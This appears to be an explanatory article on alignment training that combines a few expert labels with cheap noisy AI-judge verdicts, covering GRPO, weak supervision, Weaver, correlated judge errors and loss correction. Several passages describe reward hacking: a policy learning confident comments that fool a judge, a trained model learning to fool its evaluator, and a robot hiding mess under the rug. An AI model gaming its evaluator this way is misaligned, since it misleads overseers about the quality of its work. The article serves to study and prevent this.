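# Combining scarce trusted labels with cheap noisy signals in alignment training

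## Scarce trusted labels and plentiful noisy ones

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already predicts text so that it gives answers people would judge correct, helpful and safe. This relies on judgements of the model's answers, which vary widely in cost and accuracy. An expert can read a program line by line and say fairly reliably whether it works. Another language model can judge the same program in seconds, for almost nothing, but will often be wrong. Experts cannot review every answer that a training run produces, and a model trained only on the cheap judgements learns their mistakes too. Methods for using both kinds of judgement come from programmatic weak supervision, which merges the outputs of many crude labelling rules, from research on learning from mislabelled data, and from statistical techniques that correct a large cheap sample with a small accurate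 one.

A trusted label is a judgement that developers treat as correct but cannot afford to collect for most examples. A noisy signal is a cheap automatic judgement that is often wrong. It may come from an AI judge (a language model prompted to grade answers), a heuristic such as checking that a program runs without crashing, or a learned scorer.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives 2026 prices of at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, for one human preference judgement, and less than a cent for one from a frontier model. At $10 each, 10,000 human judgements cost $100,000, while the same number from a model costs under $100. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but biased. Calling human labels "trusted" is therefore a convention, and even labels treated as ground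 truth can contain many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, reports errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions that researchers routinely use as ground truth.

### Origins of the problem

The question predates today's language models. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) posed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designer wants the robot to satisfy a user who has spent hours inspecting the result. Nobody can inspect that thoroughly for every training run, so the designer relies on questions that are easier to answer, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. They proposed consulting the true objective rarely and an imperfect proxy often.

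The paper's framework for this was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of attempts, although its designers care about all of them. These attempts may be a random subset, or the system may choose which ones to ask about. The simplest approach is to ignore every attempt without a visible reward, but this makes learning very slow. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every reward were visible, partly by finding proxies that predict the true reward and the conditions under which they hold. The robot might discover that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is nearly as useful. The idea came from an informal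 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, who also proposed an algorithm that uses the easily obtained signal to reduce variance.

Amodei and colleagues also saw a safety benefit. Sweeping a mess under the rug breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so a robot that relies on that link has a reason to leave the mess visible. This holds only if the detailed evaluation includes checking under the rug often enough to affect training.

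Finn, Yu and colleagues introduced the first practical algorithm for large neural networks the same year, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They split a simulated robot's situations into a small set where it could observe its reward and a larger set where it could not. They trained a policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) in the small set, then treated its behaviour there as a demonstration and used it to infer a reward function for the other situations while training a new policy. The new policy generalized better than the original, and better than one trained with a reward predictor fitted directly to the observed rewards. This setting has no noisy signal, because the extra experience is unlabelled. An AI judge labels every example, so the developer has to decide how far to trust its labels.

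*Concrete Problems* came closer to that situation with distant supervision, in which people give hints about many decisions at once instead of judging a few. A person might tell a language system that the average sentence contains at least one noun, or write rules that each produce many weak labels. Amodei and colleagues warned that such methods usually assume independent examples from a fixed distribution. A system whose actions change what it sees next can violate that assumption.

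Shlegeris (2024) later framed the problem as one of cost in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Shlegeris argued that in the more central case, people could assess any single AI action given enough time, but there are too many actions to give each one that time. This differs from the common picture, in which the actions are too subtle for any human to assess. A developer then has to set an oversight budget per action, and better techniques buy more quality for the same money. Shlegeris also suggested that if larger models learn from fewer examples, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels and pay much more for each. The post left open how model scale changes that trade-off. Delay also matters, because a late review is less useful if the model has since changed.

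Shlegeris's framing also implies that if no amount of expert time would yield a correct verdict, there is no trusted label, so methods that need one to correct the noisy signal can't be used. Where trusted labels do exist, even a few may help a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that training models on another model's natural-language judgements gave results comparable to training on true labels in tasks where both were available. The main weakness was that the trained model learned to fool the evaluator, but even minimal supervision from real answers stabilized training. *CleanRM* (2026) combines plentiful noisy feedback with a little clean feedback to train models of human preference.

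### How a judgement becomes a training signal

In language model training, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over the answers it could give. A reward model is a second model that predicts human preferences or correctness, and its score serves as the reward. The usual recipe starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$), and fits a score $r$ so that

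$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes it as a single stage of training that fits the policy directly to the preferences. In either case a mislabelled pair pushes the model the wrong way.

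Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with an automatic check of the answer, such as comparing a final number with an answer key or running generated code against tests. Any procedure that scores answers like this is a verifier, from a proof checker to a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that human preferences are noisy and vary between people, while automatic checks are often less noisy but may reward an answer only rarely. Automatic checks are still sometimes wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, note that unit tests cover only some corner cases of a program, and that on harder coding tasks the tests are sparser and increasingly written by models.

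Many RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ answers, the verifier gives them rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the verifier passes six of eight answers, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failed one gets −1.73. A wrong program among the six also gets +0.58. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Gupta and Joshi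 conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

The reward in this example is an outcome reward, a single score for a finished answer. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step of an answer. "Sparse" and "dense" can therefore describe either how many examples have labels or how many steps within each example do. An expert who gives one overall verdict on each of a few programs produces labels that are sparse in both senses. A judge that gives one overall verdict on every program produces labels that are dense across examples but sparse within each. A PRM that scores every step of every answer produces labels that are dense in both senses.

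### An example with 10,000 programs

A developer has 10,000 answers to coding problems. An AI judge passes or fails each one, and experts review a random sample of 200. Of the 10,000 answers, 60% are actually correct. The judge passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers | 1,200 | 2,800 | 4,000 |
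| Total | 6,600 | 3,400 | 10,000 |

The judge passes 66% of the answers, so its pass rate overstates the share of correct ones by six points. Little of this gap is due to chance, because the standard error of a percentage from 10,000 verdicts is about half a point. More verdicts would shrink the standard error but not the gap. The experts' estimate is unbiased, but with 200 reviews its standard error is about 3.5 points. The developer can see the judge's mistakes directly only where the experts contradict it, which should happen in about 36 of the 200 reviews, on 24 wrong answers that it passed and 12 correct ones that it failed.

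The share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 0.9, is its true-positive rate, and the share of wrong answers that it passes, here 0.3, is its false-positive rate. Youden's index is the difference between them:

$$J = 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6.$$

A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1. A judge with a $J$ of zero does no better than chance, because it passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate. A judge with a negative $J$ passes wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

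These rates are realistic, though slightly optimistic about the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model verifier that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50. They also cite a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its $J$ of 0.59 is close to that of the judge in the example, but its mix of errors is the opposite. Judges of code can also be too harsh. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models often rejected correct code, and they misjudged solutions more often when asked to explain their verdicts and propose fixes.

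### Random and systematic error

$J$ reflects how often the judge is wrong, but not which answers it misjudges. If its errors are random, the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. Systematic errors recur on a recognizable kind of answer. The judge's 1,200 wrong passes could be spread evenly over all 4,000 wrong programs, or they could all be programs with long, confident comments. The table and $J$ would be the same in both cases. Reading the two dozen wrong passes in the expert sample might reveal the pattern.

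The distinction matters because, as Gupta and Joshi explain, training can teach a policy to produce or avoid whatever triggers a systematic error, while a random error has no pattern to learn. If the judge tends to pass programs with confident comments, training makes such comments more common, and the measured reward can rise while the programs get no better. Raising the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Mistakes can also spread without a policy being trained to raise the reward. A scorer trained on the judge's verdicts may reproduce the preference for confident comments, and if developers then use its outputs as labels, known as pseudo-labels, the next model learns the same preference. Passing on a labeller's mistakes in this way is called error propagation.

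### Target, regularizer and prior

A developer with both sources has to decide how to use the noisy one. Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts whether an answer is correct. Its prediction on example $i$ is $f_\theta(x_i)$, where $x_i$ now includes both the prompt and the answer. The judge gives a verdict $\tilde y_i$ on each of the $N = 10{,}000$ answers, and experts provide labels $y_j$ for $n = 200$ of them. The loss $\ell$ grows as a prediction moves away from a label.

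As a target, the noisy signal is what the model learns to match:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), \tilde y_i\big).$$

The equivalent for a policy is to maximize the judge's score as a reward. Either way, the model learns from the judge's mistakes as well as its information, so any correction has to change the labels, the loss or the reward.

As a regularizer, the noisy signal enters as an added penalty while the model trains on something else, here the expert labels:

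$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_j), y_j\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(f_\theta(x_i), \tilde y_i\big).$$

Here $d$ measures disagreement with the judge, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that disagreement is penalized. At $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and at a very large $\lambda$ it is effectively the training target. GRPO contains a penalty of the same form. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts 0.04 times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference copy of itself. That penalty pulls the policy toward an earlier model, and so toward a noisy signal only to the extent that the earlier model learned from one.

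As a prior, the noisy signal supplies a starting point that the trusted labels then revise:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{trusted}, \text{noisy}) \;\propto\; p(\text{trusted} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{noisy}).$$

The simplest practical version trains on the judge's 10,000 verdicts and then continues training on the 200 reviews. The formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of labels are independent given $\theta$. This assumption fails if the experts see the judge's verdict before giving their own.

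A regularizer and a prior can amount to the same calculation, since the logarithm of a prior acts as a penalty. But with a fixed $\lambda$, the pull toward the judge is as strong after 5,000 reviews as after 200, while the weight of a prior relative to the evidence falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of reviews. Either way, the reviews correct the judge only on the kinds of programs they cover. If the judge errs on a rare kind that makes up one answer in a thousand, a random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the model learns from the judge's labels for those programs with no direct check.

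## Merging many noisy labellers into one label

With a single AI judge, the developer in the example can find the judge's mistakes only among the 200 answers that experts reviewed. A second and third cheap judge would disagree with the first on many of the other 9,800, and each disagreement means at least one judge is wrong. Programmatic weak supervision estimates each labeller's accuracy from these patterns of agreement and disagreement, without knowing the right answers. It then merges the votes on each answer into a single label for training.

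In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates from their votes alone. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea from human labellers to rules that users write as short programs. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described the first complete system for this approach.

### From votes to a trained model

The process starts with labelling functions, which are short programs that take an example and either vote for a label or abstain. In Snorkel's running example, the task is to decide whether a sentence says that a certain chemical causes a certain disease. One function looks for the word "causes" between the two names. It votes true if the chemical comes first, false if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. Other functions look the pair up in a medical database or wrap an existing classifier. For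 the 10,000 programs, a labelling function might fail any program that crashes on a simple input and abstain on the rest. The AI judge is also a labelling function, but it never abstains.

Running every function on every example produces a table of votes. A label model then describes how those votes arise from a true label that nobody has seen. In the simplest version, function $i$ votes on an example with probability $\beta_i$, and its vote is right with probability $\alpha_i$. Suppose the true label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each vote $\Lambda_i$ is 1, −1, or 0 for an abstention. The probability of a row of votes together with a true label is

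$$P(\Lambda, Y) = \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\begin{cases}\beta_i\,\alpha_i & \text{if } \Lambda_i = Y\\ \beta_i\,(1-\alpha_i) & \text{if } \Lambda_i = -Y\\ 1-\beta_i & \text{if } \Lambda_i = 0.\end{cases}$$

The fitting procedure finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed votes most probable, summing over both possible values of $Y$ for each example, so it needs no trusted labels. Multiplying the terms together relies on the method's central assumption, that the functions err independently given the true answer. They may err often, but one function's mistake on a correct program must not make another function's mistake on it more likely.

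Given the accuracies, Bayes' rule assigns each example a probabilistic label, such as an 84% chance of being correct. The last step is to train an ordinary model $f$ on these labels. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the loss is $p\,\ell(f(x),1) + (1-p)\,\ell(f(x),0)$, so an uncertain label has less influence than a confident one. The trained model can then handle examples on which every labelling function abstained.

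In Snorkel, estimating the labelling functions' accuracies improved the final model's performance by 5.81% compared with weighting all functions equally. On average, the results came within 3.60% of those from large hand-labelled training sets. *Data Programming* proves that error shrinks with the number of unlabelled examples at the same rate as it does with the number of labelled examples in ordinary training. The proof depends on two demanding conditions. The label model must correctly describe how the votes arise, and the votes must contain all the information in the example's features about the answer.

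### How agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem odd that votes alone can show who is right. The reason is that if two voters err independently, the main thing that makes them agree more than chance would is the truth. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let voter $i$ have true-positive rate $t_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$. Two independent voters both pass an answer with probability

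$$P(\text{both pass}) = \pi\, t_1 t_2 + (1-\pi)\, f_1 f_2.$$

Voter $i$'s overall pass rate is $m_i = \pi t_i + (1-\pi) f_i$. If the votes had nothing to do with each other, both would pass an answer with probability $m_1 m_2$. Subtracting this from the line above leaves the excess agreement:

$$c_{12} = P(\text{both pass}) - m_1 m_2 = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_1 J_2,$$

where $J_i = t_i - f_i$ is Youden's index. Two voters give one equation with two unknown indices. A third voter brings the count to three equations and three unknowns, which have the solution

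$$J_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,c_{23}}}.$$

Suppose the developer adds a second judge, B, and a heuristic, C, to the original judge, A. A passes 90% of correct answers, B 80% and C 70%, and each passes 30% of wrong ones. The developer doesn't know these rates, but can count votes. A passes 6,600 answers, B 6,000 and C 5,400. A and B both pass 4,680, where unrelated votes would give 3,960, so the excess is 720 answers, or 0.072. The excess is 0.0576 for A and C, and 0.048 for B and C. The expert reviews put $\pi$ at about 0.6, so

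$$J_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.072 \times 0.0576}{0.24 \times 0.048}} = 0.6.$$

A's true-positive rate is then $m_A + (1-\pi)J_A = 0.90$, and its false-positive rate is $m_A - \pi J_A = 0.30$. The same steps give the rates for B and C. The only trusted input is $\pi$. With 200 reviews, its standard error is 3.5 percentage points, and an error of that size changes $J_A$ by about 0.01. The square root does not determine the sign of $J_A$, because voters who are all worse than chance also agree with one another, so the method has to assume that most voters are better than chance.

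Bayes' rule now turns each pattern of votes into a label.

| A | B | C | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 3,024 | 108 | 97% |
| pass | pass | fail | 1,296 | 252 | 84% |
| pass | fail | pass | 756 | 252 | 75% |
| fail | pass | pass | 336 | 252 | 57% |
| pass | fail | fail | 324 | 588 | 36% |
| fail | pass | fail | 144 | 588 | 20% |
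| fail | fail | pass | 84 | 588 | 13% |
| fail | fail | fail | 36 | 1,372 | 3% |

Calling an answer correct when its probability exceeds 50% gives the right verdict on 85.5% of answers, compared with 82% for A alone. A simple majority vote gives the same verdicts here, but the probabilities also show how much confidence each verdict deserves. A two-to-one vote to pass is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct when A is the one that disagrees.

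### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI judges and reward models. The team released its system, Weaver, in 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Weaver scored every answer with 33 verifiers, turned the scores into pass or fail votes, and solved the agreement equations for all pairs of verifiers at once. It then chose the answer with the highest probability of being correct.

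Weaver uses trusted labels for about 1% of the data, or five to ten questions per benchmark, to estimate the share of correct answers and set the thresholds that turn scores into votes. It also drops verifiers that pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, which raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2% in one test.

In the main results table, Weaver picks a correct answer to 87.7% of questions. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the 100 final answers without using a verifier, reaches 72.2%, and an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models reaches 69.1%. Weaver's gains are therefore 15.5 and 18.6 points, although the paper's introduction gives them as 13.5 and 17.1. Both sets of figures overstate the benefit of the weighting itself, because the averaging baseline uses different verifiers from Weaver. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with unweighted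 averages of the same verifiers, it led by between 2.4 and 10.1 points.

The Weaver paper also tested fitting the verifiers' weights directly to trusted labels. With labels for all the data, this beat unweighted averaging by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1%, accuracy fell by 20.1 points on average, because a handful of questions is too few to determine 33 weights reliably. Weaver avoids this problem by estimating the verifiers' accuracies from their votes on all the answers.

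As in Snorkel, the merged labels can train another model. A 400-million-parameter verifier trained on Weaver's labels kept most of Weaver's accuracy (98.7% according to the paper's abstract, 98.2% according to its body) with 99.97% less computation. A model trained this way can also pick up any mistakes that the 33 verifiers share.

Weaver's label model assumes the verifiers share no biases. This assumption may have done little harm here, because the scores of the larger verifiers had an average correlation of only about 0.03. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues found each additional verifier helped less than the one before, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

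### When voters share mistakes

Suppose that B is judge A with a slightly reworded prompt and always gives the same verdict. A and B then both pass 6,600 answers, compared with 4,356 if their votes were unrelated. The formula treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it gives A a Youden's index of 0.97 instead of 0.6, and C, the only independent voter, 0.25 instead of 0.4. An index of 0.97 would require a true-positive rate above 100%, so anyone solving the equations by hand would notice a problem. But a least-squares fit restricted to rates between 0 and 100% would still put A's index at about 0.9.

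The harm is clearest where A and its copy pass an answer and C fails it. Of the 2,460 such answers, 840 are wrong, so the true chance that one is correct is 66%. With the fitted error rates, the merged label is about 99%. Even with the right error rates it would be 85%, because Bayes' rule would count A's verdict twice.

*Data Programming* lets users declare that two labelling functions are similar, and Snorkel tries to detect such dependencies from the votes. Exact copies are easy to spot, but shared blind spots in models from different companies are much harder to recognize, because the votes look the same whether two models agree on the truth or on a mistake.

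Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

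Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). In alignment training, a judge similar to the policy is therefore likely to accept the policy's characteristic mistakes.

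A formula from survey sampling expresses the cost of shared errors as a number of effective votes. If $n$ labellers' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the average of their votes is about as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent labellers. As $n$ grows, this approaches a ceiling of $1/\bar\rho$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to judges from seven model families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used it for a panel that checks labels for e-commerce products, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, for judges that compare pairs of answers.

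| Source | Labellers | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges from 5 open-weight models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier judges were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli's nine judges labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote matched that of 100 human labellers on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have matched it on about 94%. The nine judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were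 independent.

Differences in question difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the human labellers disagreed, explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The correlation was also similar on a benchmark of answer pairs with clearer right answers. Hard questions might still explain part of the gap, since everyone is more likely to get them wrong, and some of the human majorities were narrow.

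A panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate. Kohli's best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every task, whereas the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open-weight ones and got 3.8 effective votes, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges in the table.

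### What a few trusted labels can repair

A small trusted set can be used to identify labellers that do more harm than good. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that check room and poster designs. Like the original labelling functions, each program votes true or false or abstains. Weaver failed on these votes when it used only its own filter, which is based on pass rates. Zhang and colleagues then tested every program on about ten layouts that a user had labelled, and kept only those that did well. With this filter, Weaver generally outperformed majority voting and weights fitted to the labelled layouts.

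Trusted labels can also reveal duplicate judges. The developer's 200 reviews should reveal about 36 mistakes by judge A. An independent judge with the same error rates would make about 8 of the same mistakes, but the copy makes all 36, so the developer can identify the copy and drop it.

Partial overlap is harder to deal with. Hossain and colleagues simulated a group of judges failing together by changing the reference labels on up to a fifth of 2,000 answer pairs. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the number of effective votes misleadingly appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0. Ranking the pairs by their support outside the vulnerable group made the retained labels 2 to 5 points more accurate, but this requires knowing which judges are in that group. They also used 100 trusted labels to choose among voting methods, but the gain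 of 0.12 points was within statistical error. On eight fact-checking datasets, the procedure chose plain majority voting every time.

Reweighting judges can't correct an error they all make, such as passing a wrong program. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method, and also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting, and on the main dataset Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

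Expert reviews can show what share of unanimous passes are wrong, and training can correct for a known error rate, but neither identifies which unreviewed programs are wrong. If most of the mistakes experts find are in programs with long, confident comments, the developer can write a labelling function that checks such programs another way, such as by running more tests.

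## Training on noisy labels corrected for their error rates

If the judge's errors are random, the developer can train on its verdicts without knowing which ones are wrong. The developer estimates the judge's error rates from the 200 expert reviews, then uses them to adjust the training loss so that on average it equals the loss true labels would have given.

### What a model learns from uncorrected verdicts

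Suppose the developer trains a model on the 10,000 verdicts as they stand. The model has no way to predict random errors, so with enough data its best prediction for an answer is the chance that the judge passes it. If everything the model can see about an answer implies a probability $q$ that it is correct, that chance is

$$0.9\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.6\,q.$$

The model therefore scores a clearly correct program at 90% and a clearly wrong one at 30%. Both scores are inaccurate, but they are in the right order, as they would be for any judge with a positive Youden's index $J$. A developer with plenty of data who only wants to rank answers could therefore leave random errors uncorrected. Setting a pass mark does require the correction, because a cutoff of 50% on the uncorrected scores would accept any program with more than a one-in-three chance of being correct.

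Systematic errors don't average out. The model can learn the pattern behind them, and more data only makes it surer of that pattern.

Averaging also fails when a model can fit each label individually, as large networks can. These networks tend to learn the patterns in correctly labelled examples first and memorize randomly mislabelled ones later. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first part of this pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Accuracy at first rose about equally on both halves, and then accuracy on the mislabelled half fell behind.

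*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured the damage from label noise on a simpler task, classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, by flipping some of the training labels at random.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
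| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduced performance by less than four points. With 40% flipped, Qwen2 ended up not far above chance, even though most labels were still right and unlimited data would therefore have produced the right classifier. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

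### Correcting the loss

Subtracting the judge's false-positive rate from its overall pass rate and dividing by $J$ recovers the true share of correct answers:

$$\frac{0.66-0.30}{0.60} = 0.60.$$

The same arithmetic works on a single verdict. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the correction turns a pass into $(1-0.3)/0.6 = 1.17$ and a fail into $(0-0.3)/0.6 = -0.5$. Correct answers pass nine times in ten, so their corrected scores average 1. Wrong answers pass three times in ten, so theirs average 0. Any one score may be badly wrong, but the errors cancel when averaged over many answers.

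In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to do this to a loss function. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, and let $\ell(q,1)$ and $\ell(q,0)$ be the losses for predicting $q$ when the answer is correct and when it is wrong. The corrected losses are

$$\ell^{\leftarrow}(q,\text{pass}) = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell(q,1)-(1-t)\,\ell(q,0)}{t-f}, \qquad \ell^{\leftarrow}(q,\text{fail}) = \frac{t\,\ell(q,0)-f\,\ell(q,1)}{t-f}.$$

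For the example judge, a pass contributes $1.17\,\ell(q,1) - 0.17\,\ell(q,0)$ to the loss, the same as a label of 1.17. Averaged over the judge's random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes and named it backward correction. They put the error rates in a matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ receives label $j$, and multiply the vector of losses by $T^{-1}$. For the judge,

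$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix},$$

and its determinant is $J$. A judge no better than chance has a determinant of zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the correction doesn't exist.

They also described forward correction, which changes the prediction instead of the loss. The model still outputs $q$, but training converts it into the implied chance of a pass and compares that with the verdict. With the usual logarithmic loss,

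$$\ell^{\rightarrow}(q,\text{pass}) = -\log(0.3+0.6\,q), \qquad \ell^{\rightarrow}(q,\text{fail}) = -\log(0.7-0.6\,q).$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives the same model as training on true labels.

In practice, forward correction usually works better than backward correction. Patrini and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, using the true matrix. When they gave 60% of the images in five classes the label of a similar class, accuracy was 53.6% without correction, 74.3% with backward correction and 87.6% with forward correction, compared with 90.1% on the original labels. When they changed 20% of labels at random, forward correction raised accuracy by about a point and backward correction lowered it by more than three. They suspected that inverting the matrix or changing the shape of the loss made backward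 correction worse. Another possible reason is that the backward loss has a negative term, which makes the loss on a passed answer fall without limit as $q$ approaches 1 and pushes a network that can memorize verdicts towards extreme predictions. The forward loss on a pass can't fall below $-\log 0.9$.

Correction also makes each label less informative. In Natarajan and colleagues' bound, the error from limited data grows as $1/J$, so the number of examples needed grows as $1/J^2$. By that measure, the judge's 10,000 verdicts are about as informative as 3,600 true labels. With a $J$ of 0.1, they would be as informative as 100.

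### Estimating the error rates

These formulas require $t$ and $f$ to be known, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) called the bottleneck in applying them. Patrini and colleagues estimated the matrix without trusted labels by assuming that the examples a network most confidently assigned to each class truly belonged to it. On heavily mislabelled handwritten digits, forward correction reached 64.9% accuracy with the estimated matrix, compared with 97.3% with the true one.

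The developer can instead estimate the rates from the expert reviews. About 80 of the 200 reviewed answers are wrong, so the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 5 points. If the estimate came out at 25% instead of 30%, the corrected share of correct answers would be $(0.66-0.25)/0.65$, or 63%. In training, the same error would give wrong answers an average label of 0.08 instead of 0. This does little harm because it doesn't favour one kind of wrong answer over another. The error matters more with a weaker judge. If a judge passes 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, estimating its false-positive rate at 45% would give a corrected share of 47% when the true share is 60%.

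The corrected share has a standard error of about 4.4 points after allowing for error in both rates, compared with 3.5 for the reviews alone. Correction is therefore a poor way to estimate the share. Subtracting the judge's average error makes better use of the reviews and requires no model of how the judge errs. Correction is useful for training because it supplies a usable label for all 10,000 answers.

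Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced gold loss correction, which combines trusted labels with forward correction. They first trained a network to predict the noisy labels, then ran it on the trusted examples. Averaging its predicted probabilities over all trusted examples of class $i$ gave row $i$ of the matrix used in forward correction. They then trained a second network on the noisy examples with forward correction and on the trusted ones with the ordinary loss. Using probabilities gave better estimates than counting the first network's top guesses, which exaggerate the most common label.

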